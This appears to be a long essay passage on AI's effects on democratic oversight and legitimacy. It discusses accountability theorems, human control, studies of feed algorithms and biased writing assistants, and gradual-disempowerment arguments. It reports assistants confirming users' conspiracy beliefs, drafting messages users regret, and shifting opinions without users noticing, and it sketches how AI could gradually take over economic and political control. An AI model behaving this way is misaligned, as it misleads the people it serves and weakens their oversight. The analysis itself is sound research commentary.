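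An example in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* helps explain why this is hard. To choose between two temperature-controlled water baths, Ashby would expose both to similar disturbances for a day and buy the one whose temperature stayed steadier. Voters can't compare governments this way, because they see one at a time, each in different conditions. Ashby also pointed out that people in a well air-conditioned room can't tell what the weather is like outside. Similarly, people under a capable government may not realise how much trouble it has protected them from, so they may give it too little credit.

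An election is also a blunt way to control any particular AI system. A voter who is angry about the evening buses but pleased with the schools has only one vote to respond to both. Voting on results can remove a government that has done badly overall, which is valuable, but it gives the next government very little information about which system to fix.

### Switching it off

A court or council can stop a system without knowing how it works, as an Arkansas judge did when he temporarily blocked cuts to disabled people's care. Whoever stops it has to know that the system is doing more harm than stopping it would, and needs the authority to act. There also has to be something to put in its place.

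An organisation can easily stop meeting that last condition without noticing. Suppose a benefits office decides 20,000 claims a month with 200 staff, who handle 100 each. It then introduces an AI system and keeps only 20 of the staff. A court still has the legal power to stop the system, but doing so would now leave 18,000 people a month without a decision.

Caputo raises a similar problem about past decisions. If a court set aside everything a flawed system had decided, millions of people might have to wait for new decisions, including many whose original ones were right. He therefore describes other remedies, such as sending the matter back to the agency while the decisions stand, ordering the agency to correct one specific fault, or requiring an outside audit. In Ashby's terms, these give the court more than two responses.

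Stopping or correcting one AI system can also achieve more than correcting one official. When an appeal overturns a decision by one of a thousand claims examiners, the other 999 carry on as before, and that examiner may too. If a court makes an agency correct a model, the correction affects every later case the model handles.

Suppliers can make their systems harder to replace. Caputo wants government contracts to include the right to audit a system and to move to another supplier. He thinks governments may need to build their own systems for core functions. He also argues that a supplier's system should not make decisions that affect people's rights if it is too secret to evaluate.

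### The Accountability Horizon

Audits, complaints and court orders work best when someone has to answer for what a system does. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue in *The Accountability Horizon* (April 2026) that this can become impossible. According to their theorem, once AI agents are sufficiently autonomous, nobody can fairly divide responsibility for some outcomes among the individuals involved.

Tibebu and Shemtaga model a group of people and AI agents who influence one another. They measure each agent's *executive autonomy*, which is roughly the share of its actions that come from its own policy rather than from what its human supervisor would do. They also measure its *epistemic autonomy*, which is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They multiply the two, so an agent that scores 0.9 and 0.8 has a combined autonomy of 0.72.

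They then set four conditions for dividing up responsibility:

- Only those who helped to cause an outcome bear any responsibility for it.
- Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome.
- At least one share is large enough to matter.
- The shares add up to 100 per cent.

The theorem applies only if people and AI are part of the same feedback loop. For example, an AI agent advises a trader, the trader's response changes what a second agent does, and that agent's actions influence the first. Let n be the number of members in the smallest such loop and A the lowest combined autonomy of any AI agent in such loops. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that each member's probability of foreseeing what the loop will jointly produce is at most 1 − A. Under the second condition, the members' shares of responsibility can then add up to at most n(1 − A). If A is greater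 than 1 − 1/n, this total is less than 1, so some of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. In an invented trading firm with A = 0.62, the shares of responsibility can add up to 1.14, so all of it can be assigned. If A rises to 0.70, the shares can add up to only 0.90, and 10 per cent of the responsibility is left unassigned. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that more audits or oversight boards would not help unless they also made the agents less autonomous.

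There is a threshold only when people and AI systems form a loop, each reacting to the other. In one of the paper's examples, 20 officials and staff use four AI systems, including one that summarises public comments. The officials review what the systems produce, but the systems don't react to the officials while the decision is being made, so the theorem doesn't apply, however autonomous the systems are. The town's budget consultation had no loop either. If the model had adapted its summary to the official's comments while she adapted her instruction to its drafts, they would have formed a loop with a threshold of 0.5.

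The proof has a serious gap. A formula in the paper's appendix starts with how common an outcome is and adds what a person learns from her information, but the lemma on which the theorem rests leaves out that starting frequency. Suppose a trading loop loses money on 60 per cent of days. Each of the three members can foresee a loss with 60 per cent probability without knowing anything about the agents' reasoning. Their permitted shares could add up to 180 per cent, leaving no shortfall, but with A = 0.70 the lemma would limit each share to 30 per cent.

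The second condition is also too strict for rare accidents, even when no AI is involved. If a drunk driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting someone on the way home, the condition would limit his responsibility for the collision to 0.1 per cent. Most people would hold him fully responsible, because he chose to take the risk. Likewise, a company that releases an agent knowing it can't predict what the agent will do can be responsible for the result.

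The theorem also divides responsibility only among individuals, whereas courts can hold several defendants each liable for the whole harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention this practice and accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome. They also acknowledge that they used their 3,000 computer-generated groups to test only whether the model behaved as their formulas predicted.

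Their focus on feedback is still useful, because a feedback loop makes it harder to work out who caused what. They suggest preventing AI agents from watching their reviewers and adapting to them within the same decision. An organisation could do this whether or not the theorem holds.

### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven also discuss the drunk driver in a different account of control, which they proposed in 2018 in response to a debate about autonomous weapons. Diplomats and campaigners wanted such weapons to remain under "meaningful human control", but the phrase had no agreed definition. The philosophers proposed two necessary conditions for such control.

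The first condition is *tracking*, which requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts on which those reasons depend. If the reasons or the facts were different, its behaviour would change accordingly. The paper's example of the problem is an image classifier that appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow in the background. It gave the right answers for the wrong reason, and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

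People can test whether a model tracks relevant reasons without knowing anything about its internal calculations. The town official could add ten invented comments about night shifts to the file and see whether the summary changed. If it stayed the same, she would know that the model was not responding to a reason that mattered to the council.

The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. That person doesn't have to be present when the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink.

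Tracing can fail even if the people involved together know everything they need to. In one of the philosophers' examples, programmers understand a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so no one both understands it and feels responsible for its use. The same could happen in the town if the software company knew that its model dropped rare points, while the councillors, who would answer for the decision, thought the summary was complete.

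Neither condition requires anyone to follow a system's internal steps, so both are more realistic than requiring full understanding. They are also stricter than just giving a person an "approve" button. Organisations can also meet them by simplifying the system's surroundings. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has its own lane. In Ashby's terms, the lane reduces the number of disturbances.

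A system can meet both conditions and still make bad decisions if it responds reliably to its owner's bad reasons. The account also doesn't specify whose reasons should count, so the cleaner and the council could agree on the definition and still disagree about whether the model was under control.

### AI as a way to see into government

AI may also make it easier for people to understand their governments. Caputo develops this idea most fully, in a paper whose subtitle refers to "the Scrutable State". He defines *scrutability* as how easily people who took no part in a decision can understand it and work out who was responsible. He thinks American government had lost much of its scrutability before it adopted AI. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency recently took three years to change one number in its air quality standard for fine particles, received 700,000 comments, and published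 a 200-page explanation.

Caputo blames what he calls the *capability-accountability trap*. Governments need experts to deal with complicated problems, but judges, legislators and citizens can't easily check what experts do. American courts have responded by checking procedure, such as whether an agency kept records, gave reasons and answered objections. Agencies then write long documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, which makes their decisions even harder for others to follow.

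AI could make collective decisions easier to understand. A resident could ask how a proposed rule would affect her and get an answer with links to the relevant pages. A legislator's assistant could ask how an agency's conclusion would change if it gave more weight to future harms. Caputo also points out that human officials are opaque, since a claims examiner may not know why she really refused a claim. Researchers can at least experiment on a model and examine its internal workings, although current techniques reveal only part of what large models do.

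He would require agencies to keep a *Model and System Dossier* for each AI system they rely on. It would record the system's purpose, its data, its error rates for different groups, every significant change and the officials responsible. If an agency had also passed independent audits, courts would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable, though challengers could still win by proving a specific flaw.

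Caputo argues that the cost of overseeing government has always grown at least as fast as government's complexity, and that AI can help only if this changes. He thinks it might, because checking an answer usually takes less work than producing it, and one audit can cover many decisions. A £200,000 audit adds £20 to the cost of each decision if the system makes 10,000 of them, but only 20p if it makes a million. Caputo accepts that his proposal will fail if audit costs rise in step with the complexity of the models. He also wants people to settle questions of value, such as how much money to spend on reducing a risk, with AI only setting out the choice.

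This is a strong case, particularly for people who have never been able to afford a lawyer or read a 200-page document. Without an imperfect explanation from AI, they would often have none.

Residents who use an AI assistant to understand a proposal depend on a second system they can't check. The agency behind the proposal might run the assistant, and could design it to stress the benefits and play down the drawbacks. Links to the original documents let residents check whether the sources support an answer, but they don't show what the assistant left out. An assistant summarising the town's consultation for the cleaner might omit the night workers, as the council's model did.

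Using one AI system to check another works less well if both tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an agency's model misses 5 per cent of the serious problems in its cases, and an overseer's AI assistant misses 20 per cent of those it examines. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent of the problems will escape both. If the assistant misses 60 per cent of the problems that the agency's model missed, 3 per cent will escape both. The assistant still helps, but much less than the overseer would expect from its overall record.

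Caputo would require agencies to present credible alternatives with the best arguments for them, and would have an independent body check samples of what the assistants told people. He describes a chain of trust in which courts rely on auditors and auditors rely on tests, and argues that people can check the whole chain against results. This argument is convincing where someone can eventually establish the right answer, as when a claimant wins an appeal. It is less convincing for a consultation, because no later event shows who was left out.

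People can therefore use a second system without seeing inside it, as long as they can test it. An overseer can plant known errors in a set of documents and count how many the assistant finds. Opponents of a proposal can use an assistant from a different supplier, and they have a motive to look for what the agency's assistant omitted. These checks need people willing to do them, and would be much weaker if one company supplied both sides.

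The table compares these methods by the four kinds of awareness that a participant may have of a system.

| Method | That the system is in use | How it works in general | What effect it has | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting aims and rules in advance | Needed before it starts | Needed to predict likely mistakes | Needed later, to check that it follows the rules | Needed |
| Random audits | Needed by the auditor | Helps the auditor decide whose cases to sample | The audit provides it, except for rare errors | Needed, or nobody will act on the findings |
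| Complaints | Helpful | Not needed | Needed by the person harmed | Needed |
| Voting on results | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, along with some idea of the cause | Voters need to know which politicians are responsible |
| Stopping or replacing the system | Needed | Not needed | Needed, along with the effect of doing without it | Needed |
| Using an AI assistant to examine decisions | Needed if the decision involved AI | Needed for the assistant, so that people know its weaknesses | The assistant may provide it | The assistant may provide it |

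## Would people notice that they were losing influence?

People will notice if their benefit payments stop. They are less likely to notice that their political views shifted a little over one summer, or that their council takes less account of residents than it did ten years ago. Researchers have often measured whether technology influences people, but have much less often asked whether those people knew it. A study may answer only one of these questions.

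### A summer on X

In 2023 the social media platform X let users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. In the algorithmic feed, the default, a program chose and ordered the posts and added some from other accounts. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

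About three quarters of the participants had already been using the algorithmic feed, so the researchers could run two experiments at once, turning the algorithm on for some people who had been without it and off for some who had been using it. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who kept the feed they had.

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
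|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The estimates for switching the algorithm on come from about 1,200 people or fewer, so they are imprecise, and the effect on views of the Trump investigations could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points. The evidence was stronger when the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which also moved in a conservative direction. Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect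 on any of the political views.

The researchers think the accounts people followed help to explain why the two switches had such different results. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and political activists, and cut posts from news organisations by more than half. People who were new to it began to follow conservative activists. The researchers found that if these people had gone back to the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never left it. Turning the algorithm off would not have removed these posts, because the users had chosen to follow the accounts that posted them.

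That explanation may be incomplete. Choosing the chronological feed took some effort, and people who chose it may have differed from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, such as wanting more control. X could also have changed its algorithm during the study without telling anyone.

### Testing influence by removing it

In an earlier experiment during the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move some Facebook and Instagram users from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one. The change altered how much political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

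Gauthier and colleagues point out that this experiment only switched an algorithm off, and that doing so on X also had no detectable effect on political attitudes. The Meta result therefore can't rule out that the algorithms had influenced people earlier. It isn't evidence that they had, though, because Meta's platforms may work differently from X. Finding out would require switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the platforms without it.

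A user who wonders whether her feed has affected her faces the same problem. If she tested this by turning the algorithm off for a few weeks, her opinions probably wouldn't change, and she might wrongly conclude that it had never influenced her.

Participants knew which feed they were using, but the outcomes that Gauthier and colleagues list do not include whether participants thought the feed had changed their minds. They would have found its effect hard to detect. If 100 friends had all turned the algorithm on, five or six more of them would have called the Trump investigations unacceptable by September than if they had left it off. They could easily have put that down to the news, which was full of the investigations that summer. The researchers could separate the two causes only because they had a comparison group that lived through the same news.

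### Suggestions that people did not think had influenced them

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about contested social questions with an AI assistant that suggested sentence completions favouring one side. Across two experiments with 2,582 people, participants' survey answers after the task moved towards the assistant's position. Most did not realise that the suggestions were biased or that the assistant had influenced them.

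Similar suggestions had a weaker effect when people just read them as fixed text, so writing with the assistant seems to strengthen the effect. Perhaps people who accept a suggestion come to treat it as their own thought. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

The failure of the warnings is a problem for any policy that relies on disclosure. If the cleaner's assistant carried a notice that it might be biased, she would know in general how it could mislead her, but it might still shift her opinion of the evening buses. The experiments don't show how long such a shift would last. Not every change of mind is a loss of epistemic agency, since an assistant might suggest a good argument she had never considered, but she can't weigh an influence she doesn't know about.

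### What users of Claude noticed

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that people lost control in their ordinary use of AI. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models classify the conversations and summarise the patterns. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

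The researchers distinguish three ways an assistant can leave a person less able to run her own life. She may come to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really hers, or act against her own values. In one example, similar to the town's consultation, someone who wants to protect a forest has no time to write to the authorities, so she asks an AI assistant to draft her public comment, and the draft doesn't express her position.

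| What may go wrong | A typical case | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | The assistant confirms that a user is the target of a conspiracy | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Borrowed value judgements | A user asks whether her partner is a bad person and accepts the verdict | None found |
| Actions against the user's values | A user sends a message written by the assistant and regrets it | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |

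Many more conversations carried a risk of such harm without clear signs that it had occurred. The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, which appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. The researchers calculate that if an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry this risk. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about society and culture, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

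Whether users recognised the harm depended on the type of harm. Most users who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them, and some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Users who had sent messages written by Claude often regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". An angry or puzzled reply gives the sender a reason to think again, while a belief in a conspiracy can persist despite contrary evidence, especially if the assistant treats each new event as further proof.

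However, the method exaggerates this contrast. The researchers detected unwanted actions partly by looking for regret, so they would have missed people who never realised they had sent an unsuitable message, and people who regretted it but didn't go back to tell Claude. The null result for value judgements has the same weakness, because someone who has absorbed an assistant's moral opinions without noticing will not complain about it in the same conversation.

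User ratings would not have revealed the false beliefs either. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of harm, and to those in which they had adopted false beliefs. They gave lower ratings when they had acted against their own values. A company that judged its assistant by these ratings could therefore mistake some of the worst conversations for successes.

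The study covers one company's assistant and analyzes each conversation separately, so it can't track a person over several months. Some of its classifications are also wrong. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. That may reflect a change in the models, in how people used them, or in who rated conversations.

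### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that whole societies could lose control of their future without any single AI system seizing power. *Gradual disempowerment* is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces human participation.

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
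2. People keep these systems on course partly by deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do it just by being needed, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
3. If AI takes over this work, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike has little force against an employer who can manage without the strikers.
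4. Some existing incentives already reward harm, and AI will help organisations to follow them more effectively. A company that profits from addictive videos, for instance, will get better at making them.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against rules that would protect them.
6. If all these systems drift away from what people want, people could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

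The argument depends mostly on the third step. Kulveit and colleagues support it with the example of states that live on oil revenue, which can be less attentive to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. The example is suggestive, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument, because they do little paid work but still have a lot of political influence in most democracies through voting.

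Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in countries where other people still collect the taxes, staff the ministries and serve in the police. Some of those people would refuse an order to take pensioners' rights away. No country has run without people in these jobs, so no one knows how long legal rights would last in one that did. Norway does suggest that strong institutions can survive a change in where a government's money comes from if people build them before the change.

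The final step is also a much stronger claim than the ones before it. People could lose a lot of influence and still keep enough to protect their food, homes and basic rights. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons the decline might go further, such as AI systems outbidding people for land and energy, but these are possibilities rather than forecasts backed by evidence.

### Why prosperity could hide the loss

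Kulveit and colleagues expect that people might become richer while losing influence. Suppose an economy produces £100 billion a year, and households decide how to spend £70 billion of it. AI then helps it grow to £1,000 billion, of which households spend £140 billion. If prices and the population stay the same, people can buy twice as much as before, but their share of spending has fallen from 70 to 14 per cent. Most of the economy now serves other purposes, such as building computers for AI companies. A family checking its bank account would see that it had more money, but not that households' share of spending had fallen.

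People might not get an early warning from their pay either. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before AI can do all of them.

Politics could look normal too. Elections would continue and politicians would still sign the laws, but they might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, draft the text and explain what it meant. Voters who judge a government by its results would have good reason to re-elect one that had made them richer. Kulveit and colleagues also observe that people find it hard to appreciate how much influence they get from being needed, because they have always been needed.

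People could notice that they were losing influence and still be unable to stop it. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that presents its author's views rather than the company's, describes a business whose AI systems can do almost everything better than people. If its human managers only slow it down, its owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI. An owner who fully understood the danger might still do so, because otherwise a competitor would. According to the essay, many people in technology expect this outcome but rarely say so openly, which makes it harder for everyone else to object in time.

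Some remedies could also make people more dependent on the state. A government might tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. That would protect people from poverty, but they would rely on payments from a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call solving an economic problem this way "shifting the burden".

### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds it implausible that societies would slide into this condition without resisting. He argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress and treat people as onlookers. In his view, they describe how each problem worsens the others but leave out the reactions that would slow the process.

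His criticism that others assume uninterrupted progress applies to some papers more than others. Ishizaki and Sugiyama state the assumption most plainly, as "no external disruptions". Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene and propose several ways to do so. Their argument depends on AI continuing to replace people, but not on steady progress. A five-year interruption would delay the outcome they fear, but would prevent it only if people used the time to protect themselves.

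Jedlička's point about resistance is stronger. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on AI use, and other protesters have gone on hunger strike against the most advanced AI research. He adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than the machine-breakers were. He even thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives, which he calls a social singularity.

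Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, protest and revolution, but mainly to explain why AI would weaken them. The two sides disagree largely about timing. The screenwriters had power in 2023 because studios still needed them to write scripts. The reactions Jedlička describes could change the outcome if people resist while employers and governments still need them, but people who wait until the loss is obvious may have little left to bargain with. Even the machine-breakers, who understood what was happening to them, usually had only a short-lived effect, as Jedlička accepts.

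People may also notice a loss but blame the wrong thing. Jedlička notes that what the public believes about the cause of job losses can matter more than the real cause. Workers might rise up against AI after losing their jobs because of poor management, or blame immigrants or a recession when AI was the cause.

He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently. That would help people notice a loss of influence, because they could compare themselves with citizens of a country who had kept more. Kulveit and colleagues think people lack such a comparison. But the country that relied less on AI might also fall behind economically, and others could then treat it as an example to avoid.

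Some powerful people have already noticed the general danger. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development. Governments can also still interrupt AI companies. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* reports that the US government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, and that the company disabled them for every customer within hours.

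This evidence counts against the idea that society would be unaware of losing influence, but it is weaker evidence that people would notice a particular loss when it happened. The writers in the autocomplete experiments were also warned, and the warning did not help them. The order to Anthropic shows that a government can act quickly, but not that ordinary citizens influenced what it did.

### Would slow institutions protect people?

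Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that how fast AI affects society will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which also changed the world without acting as independent agents.

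If they are right, people will have more time to see what is happening and respond. A hospital or a court can't hand over its work as soon as a better model appears, because it must first change its rules, training and insurance. The three authors also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which may leave matters of judgement with people for longer.

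That protection has limits. Organisations don't always wait for AI to be good at a task before they use it. Governments already use it to sort public comments, a task without a clear right answer. The United Arab Emirates' two-year plan for AI agents suggests that institutions can also choose to move fast.

A slow change is also harder to see than a sudden one. Residents would protest if their council suddenly stopped listening to them. If it listened slightly less each year, the official who remembered how things used to work might retire before anyone compared past and present. The problem would be worse if people gradually lost interest in guiding AI, as Horvitz and West fear. Kapoor and his co-authors call for institutional reform rather than relying on slowness alone to keep people safe, and they consider society's ability to withstand shocks the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

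People could lose influence even if AI replaced very few of them. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues describe government as a loop in which citizens send in their views, institutions turn those views into decisions, and the public learns the result and responds. AI can break this loop by making persuasive letters easy to write, even if every letter comes from a real person and nobody breaks a rule. Officials who can no longer tell from a letter how much its writer cares may pay less attention to all letters, including those that took an evening to write.

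### What to measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence with statistics, much as governments track unemployment. The table lists some of their suggestions and a reason each could mislead.

| Measure | What would be worrying | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of national income, counted separately from wages and capital | It rises while households direct less of the spending | People may own the AI systems and decide what they do |
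| The share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes | It rises steadily | A manager may approve every decision without reading it |
| The share of popular films, songs and articles that people mainly create | It falls | A person may have guided the AI closely |
| The complexity of new laws | People can't follow them without AI | Many people could not follow them before |
| How far voting and other democratic methods change outcomes | They change less than they used to | Opinion and policy may move together for other reasons |

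The last measure is the closest to influence, because the others mostly count how much people use AI. It is also hard to collect. Suppose a town considers 50 proposals a year that most residents oppose, and the council drops 20 of them. Five years later, it drops only 15 of 50. The residents' success rate has fallen from 40 to 30 per cent, but a fall at least that large would happen by chance about one time in six even if nothing had really changed. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of that size, someone would need about 350 such proposals from each period. One town would take seven years to produce that many, but seven similar towns could do it in one if they kept comparable records.

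The experiment on X suggests measuring AI's effects early. A government that adopts AI everywhere and switches it off ten years later to measure its effect may find none, because officials and citizens will have adapted to it. It would learn more by introducing the system gradually and choosing at random who gets it first. A council could have a model summarise nine in ten of its consultations, while officials read every comment in the rest. It could then compare how often the two kinds of consultation changed a decision, and whether rare concerns such as the night workers' reached councillors equally often. Different officials would have to handle the two groups, because those used to the model's themes might look for the same ones when reading comments themselves. Similarly, X's users could have returned to the old feed and still seen accounts they had found through the new one.

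## Can a decision bind people who cannot understand how it was made?

Even if a council ran that comparison and found that its model had not reduced residents' influence, the hospital cleaner could still object. The council expects her to accept the loss of her evening bus, but nobody at the town hall can tell her how the model condensed 2,000 comments into four pages, or what it did with hers. She might think the decision was sensible and still deny its legitimacy, meaning the council's right to bind her by it.

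### Rule by algorithms

Danaher (2016), in *The threat of algocracy*, made one of the best-known arguments for taking such complaints seriously. *Algocracy* means rule by algorithms. In outline, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A public process that makes binding decisions is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it.
2. Relying on algorithms reduces people's opportunities to do either.
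3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher modelled this on the philosopher David Estlund's discussion of *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know most. Estlund argued that knowing best doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule, even if some political decisions are better than others and some people are better at finding them. Algorithms create a similar temptation to put the best decision-makers in charge, since they may reach better decisions than the public would, in ways the public can't follow.

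People could resist by keeping algorithms out of public decisions, or accommodate them by finding new ways to stay involved. Danaher doubts that either response would succeed without risking other things people value. Keeping algorithms out, for instance, would mean giving up whatever they do better.

A lot depends on how much understanding the first premise demands. If everyone has to be able to follow the whole process, hardly any government has ever been legitimate, since few taxpayers could explain how their parliament arrived at its last budget. If it is enough for a few people to understand and take part, the town passes easily, because nine councillors voted. The argument needs a standard somewhere in between. (People do put up with markets they can't see through, but a rise in the price of tin doesn't claim anyone's obedience.)

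Understanding how a decision is made is also different from taking part in it. If the town drew lots to choose which service to cut, everyone would understand the process but nobody would have a say. The cleaner did take part, but she can't tell whether that made any difference.

Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that Danaher oversimplifies. In his view, opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads the government to violate its obligations to the public or the public's rights. If a ministry hides its reasons, for example, the secrecy may be wrong because it prevents people from appealing.

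Volkov then argues that those obligations bind human rulers but don't seem to bind an algorithm in the relevant sense. The usual standards of legitimacy therefore apply to it with less force, and critics of algocracy need a new argument.

This is a problem for critics of algocracy, a government in which an algorithm itself rules. It doesn't help the town council, because the council has its own obligations and chose to use the model. A landlord who sends a robot to mend a boiler still has to make sure the boiler works. Even in an algocracy, the algorithm's lack of obligations might count against the system, since many people would hesitate to obey a ruler that owed them nothing.

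If Volkov is right about where the wrong lies, the next question is what decision-makers owe the people they make decisions about. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) proposes that they owe duties of consideration, which concern what they should find out and believe as well as how they should act. Opaque systems sometimes lead decision-makers to violate both kinds of duty. The councillors invited the cleaner's comment, then voted without knowing whether anyone or anything had taken it into account, so they may have violated such a duty without meaning to.

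### Power that people can check

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, gives a more exact account of what people need to understand. He divides the right to bind others into two parts. Those in power must use it in the right way, by following proper procedures, and they must be the right people to use it, which in a democracy means that the public has authorised them. He then argues as follows:

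1. AI and other computational systems give some people new or greater power over others.
2. Unless the stakes are overwhelming, power is permissible only if the right people use it in the right way.
3. Neither condition is met unless reasonably competent members of the community can find out that it is met.
4. They can't find out unless those in power can explain how they make decisions, including how they use computational tools.
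5. So people who govern with AI must be able to explain how they do it.

The argument depends most on its third premise, the *publicity requirement*. To support it, Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of them tells you to pick up litter you didn't drop. A real constable's order would give you some reason to obey, but this person has no way to prove the appointment. Lazar concludes that the town tried but failed to give the constables authority.

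The example is convincing about *who* may give orders but less so about *how* they decide, because a constable with a badge would have authority even if nobody understood the software behind the appointments. For the second question, Lazar argues instead that a community protects itself from powerful people by limiting what they may do, and that these limits do little if nobody can tell when someone breaks them.

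Lazar wants people's understanding to be justified, so feeling that they understand isn't enough. In the staged vote on the minimum wage, for instance, some of the losers felt they understood a decision that no group had made.

The publicity requirement means that those in power must be able to explain their system when the community asks, at a level that a reasonably competent citizen can follow. They don't have to explain every decision to every person. If secrecy is essential, as when an army uses AI against an enemy, they can explain the system to elected representatives in private.

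Lazar wants such explanations to cover which rules the system applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated similar cases alike, whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result, and who was responsible. The town could provide much of this without tracing any of the model's internal steps. It could publish the official's instruction and the name of whoever approved it. It could also run the same comments through the model ten times and report whether the themes changed.

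Some critics say that requiring explanations holds AI to a higher standard than people, who often invent reasons for their decisions afterwards. Lazar answers that an institution can explain its procedures and evidence without examining anyone's private motives. That seems right, and it removes an excuse for unexplained AI decisions. But it also means a council can meet the requirement with a model whose inner workings nobody understands.

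### Legitimacy that nobody can see

Matthias Brinkmann, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, rejects the assumption that people must be able to tell whether their government is legitimate. Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, begins with a case that seems to count against him. Anthony's country conscripts him for a war that is just, but only for reasons that its top politicians and diplomats keep secret. However hard he looks, he will find no good argument for the war. Brinkmann agrees that it is troubling to make him fight. But he thinks the best theories of legitimacy still allow for facts that ordinary people can't discover. His main argument is short:

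1. If a way of exercising power is extremely unjust, it is illegitimate.
2. People of average ability sometimes can't find out that an extreme injustice exists.
3. So they sometimes can't find out that the power over them is illegitimate.

To show how injustice can stay hidden, Brinkmann describes Smith, a talented working-class student of colour at a prejudiced elite college. His tutors are harder on him than on others, and his classmates mock him. He fails and drops out, and everyone, including Smith, concludes that he lacked talent. Other injustices can be detected only through statistics. A Dutch parent of foreign descent, for example, could not have learned from her own case that the tax office checked parents like her more often.

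Brinkmann's argument shows only that *illegitimate* power can go unrecognised. Lazar's requirement is that when power is legitimate, people must be able to tell that it is. He can therefore accept Brinkmann's conclusion.

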